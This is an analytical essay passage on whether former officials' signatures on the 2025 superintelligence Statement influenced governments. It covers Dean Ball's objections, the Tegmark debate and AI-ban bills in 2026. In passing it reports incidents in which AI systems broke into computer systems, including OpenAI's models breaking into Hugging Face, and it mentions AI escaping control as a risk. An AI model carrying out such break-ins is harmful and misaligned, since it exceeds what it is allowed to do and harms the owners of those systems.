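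The public's indifference matters to governments too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that policymakers in democracies respond to public demand, "at least in critical constituencies". A voter can tell a pollster that superintelligence should be delayed but not consider the issue when voting, and a minister loses little by ignoring that kind of support.

### What lawmakers and leaders cited

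A few politicians responded to the Statement directly. Don Beyer, a serving Democratic congressman, commented at its launch that developers and policymakers must consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers". Zvi lists him as a signatory, but his wording sounds more like praise from someone who hadn't signed, and the Statement's website also included comments from non-signatories. Beyer called for considering the danger but did not mention a prohibition or single out the former officials.

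Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, responded with hostility, describing the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter. The signatures of Mullen and Rice may have helped the Statement get attention in government, but they did not persuade Krishnan.

Later arguments for restraint relied mostly on authorities other than former officials. Philip Hunt based his case for a moratorium mainly on AI executives and the AI Security Institute, and Darren Jones's letter of September 2026 followed warnings from two Anthropic researchers. According to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, more than 70 British parliamentarians published their call for a ban three days after the warning from Jacob Coxon, the one of the two who had resigned.

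The Call for Control that sitting leaders issued the same month follows this pattern. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland first mentions the recent break-ins by AI systems, then reports that "leading scientists and executives" are warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. It does not mention former leaders, the Statement or the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories welcome "recently launched initiatives" on frontier technologies without naming any, but that phrase is a rather poor fit for a campaign that was already a year old.

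Silence about former officials is weak evidence by itself, since leaders seldom credit petitions. Suppose leaders whom the former officials had influenced would mention them one time in five, and other leaders would do so one time in fifty. Someone who started at even odds and then read a text with no such mention should lower the probability of influence only from 50 to 45 percent. (Again, the figures are invented.)

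The Global Call launched during the General Assembly in September 2025 with former presidents among its signatories, and sitting leaders are not known to have produced a comparable text that week. They produced one at the same gathering a year later, about two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for slower progress. Because the setting was the same both years, the incidents and the executives' warnings more likely prompted the leaders' text, though AI had also become much more capable over that year.

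Executives might carry more weight than retired politicians. According to a commentary in The Jakarta Post, critics could previously dismiss calls for restraint as coming from people outside the technology industry, but this became difficult once Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all backed a slower pace. Former presidents know what governments can do, but they have no inside knowledge of the models. An executive who asks for a slowdown is also speaking against an apparent commercial interest, although a leading company might benefit from rules that hold back its rivals.

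The same commentary describes AI safety as moving from technology policy into national security, where governments accept higher economic costs to reduce a threat. That shift could give former officials more influence, because retired admirals and security advisers are more credible on national security than they would be in a dispute about copyright. They may have helped to cause the shift, even if hacking incidents were the main cause.

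The Call for Control would not show other routes of influence either. Former presidents can speak privately to current ones. The "leading scientists" may include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, whose warnings many politicians probably first saw on a list that included former officials. The earlier statements may also have made it less embarrassing for a head of government to talk about losing control of AI. The evidence favours incidents and industry warnings as the immediate cause, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution from the signatories.

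### Dean Ball's objection

Critics say governments did not adopt the Statement simply because it was too vague. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently left the White House after helping to draft Trump's AI Action Plan, made this case in October 2025. He too is a former official, but he used his freedom to oppose a prohibition. By Zvi's account, Ball considered the Statement counterproductive and said that any version detailed enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign".

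Ball gave his reasons in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira. He argued that a ban would require a law defining superintelligence, and that any plausible definition would cover systems people want. As an example, he described an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences and surpassed everyone at coding and legal reasoning. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. He expected legislators to pick a future generation of models and ban it because it sounded frightening.

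Ball also worried about what would happen after that. He thought researchers could not establish that superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a government would have to authorise some group to do so. That group would hold a monopoly, perhaps as part of a global cartel of governments, and Ball considered this dangerous too.

A permanent ban on superintelligence needs no authorised builder, but a ban that lasts until scientists agree it can be built safely may need one. This explains why Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said never to build it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, replied that he had assumed the condition about scientific agreement was a compromise to appeal to people like Ball.

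Tegmark answered in October by comparing the Statement to early demands to end child labour, whose supporters did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. In the debate Tegmark went further, saying that the law need not define superintelligence at all. He said governments could set safety standards, as they do for medicines, and require each company to satisfy independent experts that its system would not, for example, escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons.

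Tegmark used thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as his example. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not have stopped the next harmful drug, which might damage the kidneys, so regulators require trials that look for any serious harm. He wrongly claimed that thalidomide had injured more than 100,000 American babies. American regulators had refused to approve it, and nearly all the victims were born elsewhere. The true history supports his argument better, because the regulators prevented a disaster by asking for more evidence.

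Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and Tegmark agreed that he had modelled it on the rules for other technologies. That system is a stronger policy than the bare sentence in the Statement, but by describing it Tegmark conceded much of Ball's complaint about the text. People who wanted licensing and people who wanted development to stop altogether could both sign the Statement, so a government that tried to comply would not know which group to satisfy.

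Ball also doubted that licensing would stay limited to catastrophes. He argued that aviation regulators can check that a turbine blade meets a technical standard, but nobody has equivalent standards for a system that can do almost anything. A regulator with powers broad enough for the task would attract industries that wanted protection from competition, and might end up requiring companies to show that a model would not cause job losses. He conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst cases, because a company that caused $100 trillion of damage could not pay for it and nobody could sue after human extinction.

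Events since then partly support each side. The British and American bills of September 2026 show that a call for a ban can be turned into draft legislation. But critics complain that the Sanders–Casar bill would cover AI already in use, much as Ball predicted. The Statement left the problem of definition to whoever would eventually draft a law, which in Britain was ControlAI, not the former officials.

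Supporters reply that broad statements of intent should come before specific plans. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people must first learn how many others share their concern, and can then work out the specifics. On this view it helps that signing is easy, because a text that demanded money, detailed agreement or professional sacrifice would attract fewer names from a narrower range of people. But each name then carries less information, as with the endorsements that Griffiths and Simon call a "highly visible, low-cost gesture".

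### Mullen's and Rice's names a year later

The organisers presented the Statement as the work of an "unprecedented and politically diverse coalition". If its purpose was to make prohibition respectable, we would expect advocates of a ban to cite the signatories later as proof that the idea is respectable. Miotti did so in September 2026, writing for the British broadcaster LBC. He described Bannon, Mullen and Rice as "figures from across the political spectrum" and cited them as his first evidence of growing political momentum for an international ban.

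Eleven months after the launch, a different organisation used the signatories' names as the organisers had intended. But Miotti already wanted a ban and runs a campaign for one, so his article shows that the names are useful to advocates, without showing that they persuade anyone else. A minister or undecided legislator who gave the signatures as a reason for changing position would be better evidence.

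Miotti himself mostly credits other events. He wrote that Coxon's warning had made lawmakers "wake up", and he called the outcry after the resignation a prime opportunity to begin work on a ban. ControlAI could act on it so quickly because it already had a draft bill and nearly two years of contacts in Parliament, and the American signatures played no obvious part in that.

The evidence that support crosses party lines is mixed. The British letter had supporters from several parties, and Miotti says ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. He also quotes the vice-president, JD Vance, telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". That is about as close as a member of the Trump administration has come to backing a prohibition, but Vance was appealing to companies rather than proposing a government ban. Sanders and Casar, who introduced the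 American ban, are both on the left. Bannon's signature may have made it easier for a Republican to join them, but Trump's opposition to international control of AI probably matters more to most Republicans in Congress.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

By late November 2026, governments had not come close to the working, enforceable red lines that the Global Call's organisers wanted by the end of the year. Their easier target was a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement that would open negotiations.

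The Call for Control and the Paris Call deal mainly with testing and disclosure, so neither counts as government support for prohibitions. Autonomous weapons are the area where governments came closest to backing a prohibition, because some ministers supported negotiations on a binding instrument. But these weapons are only one of the organisers' ten examples, and campaigners were seeking a treaty on them long before the Global Call existed.

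António Guterres's late-November request for a framework within a year implies that he did not expect one by 31 December. The General Assembly adopts many of its resolutions in December, so the organisers could still have got the weaker of their two outcomes in the final weeks. A treaty was never likely in that time. The unusually quick landmine treaty took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing ceremony, even though governments had already agreed on which weapon they wanted to ban.
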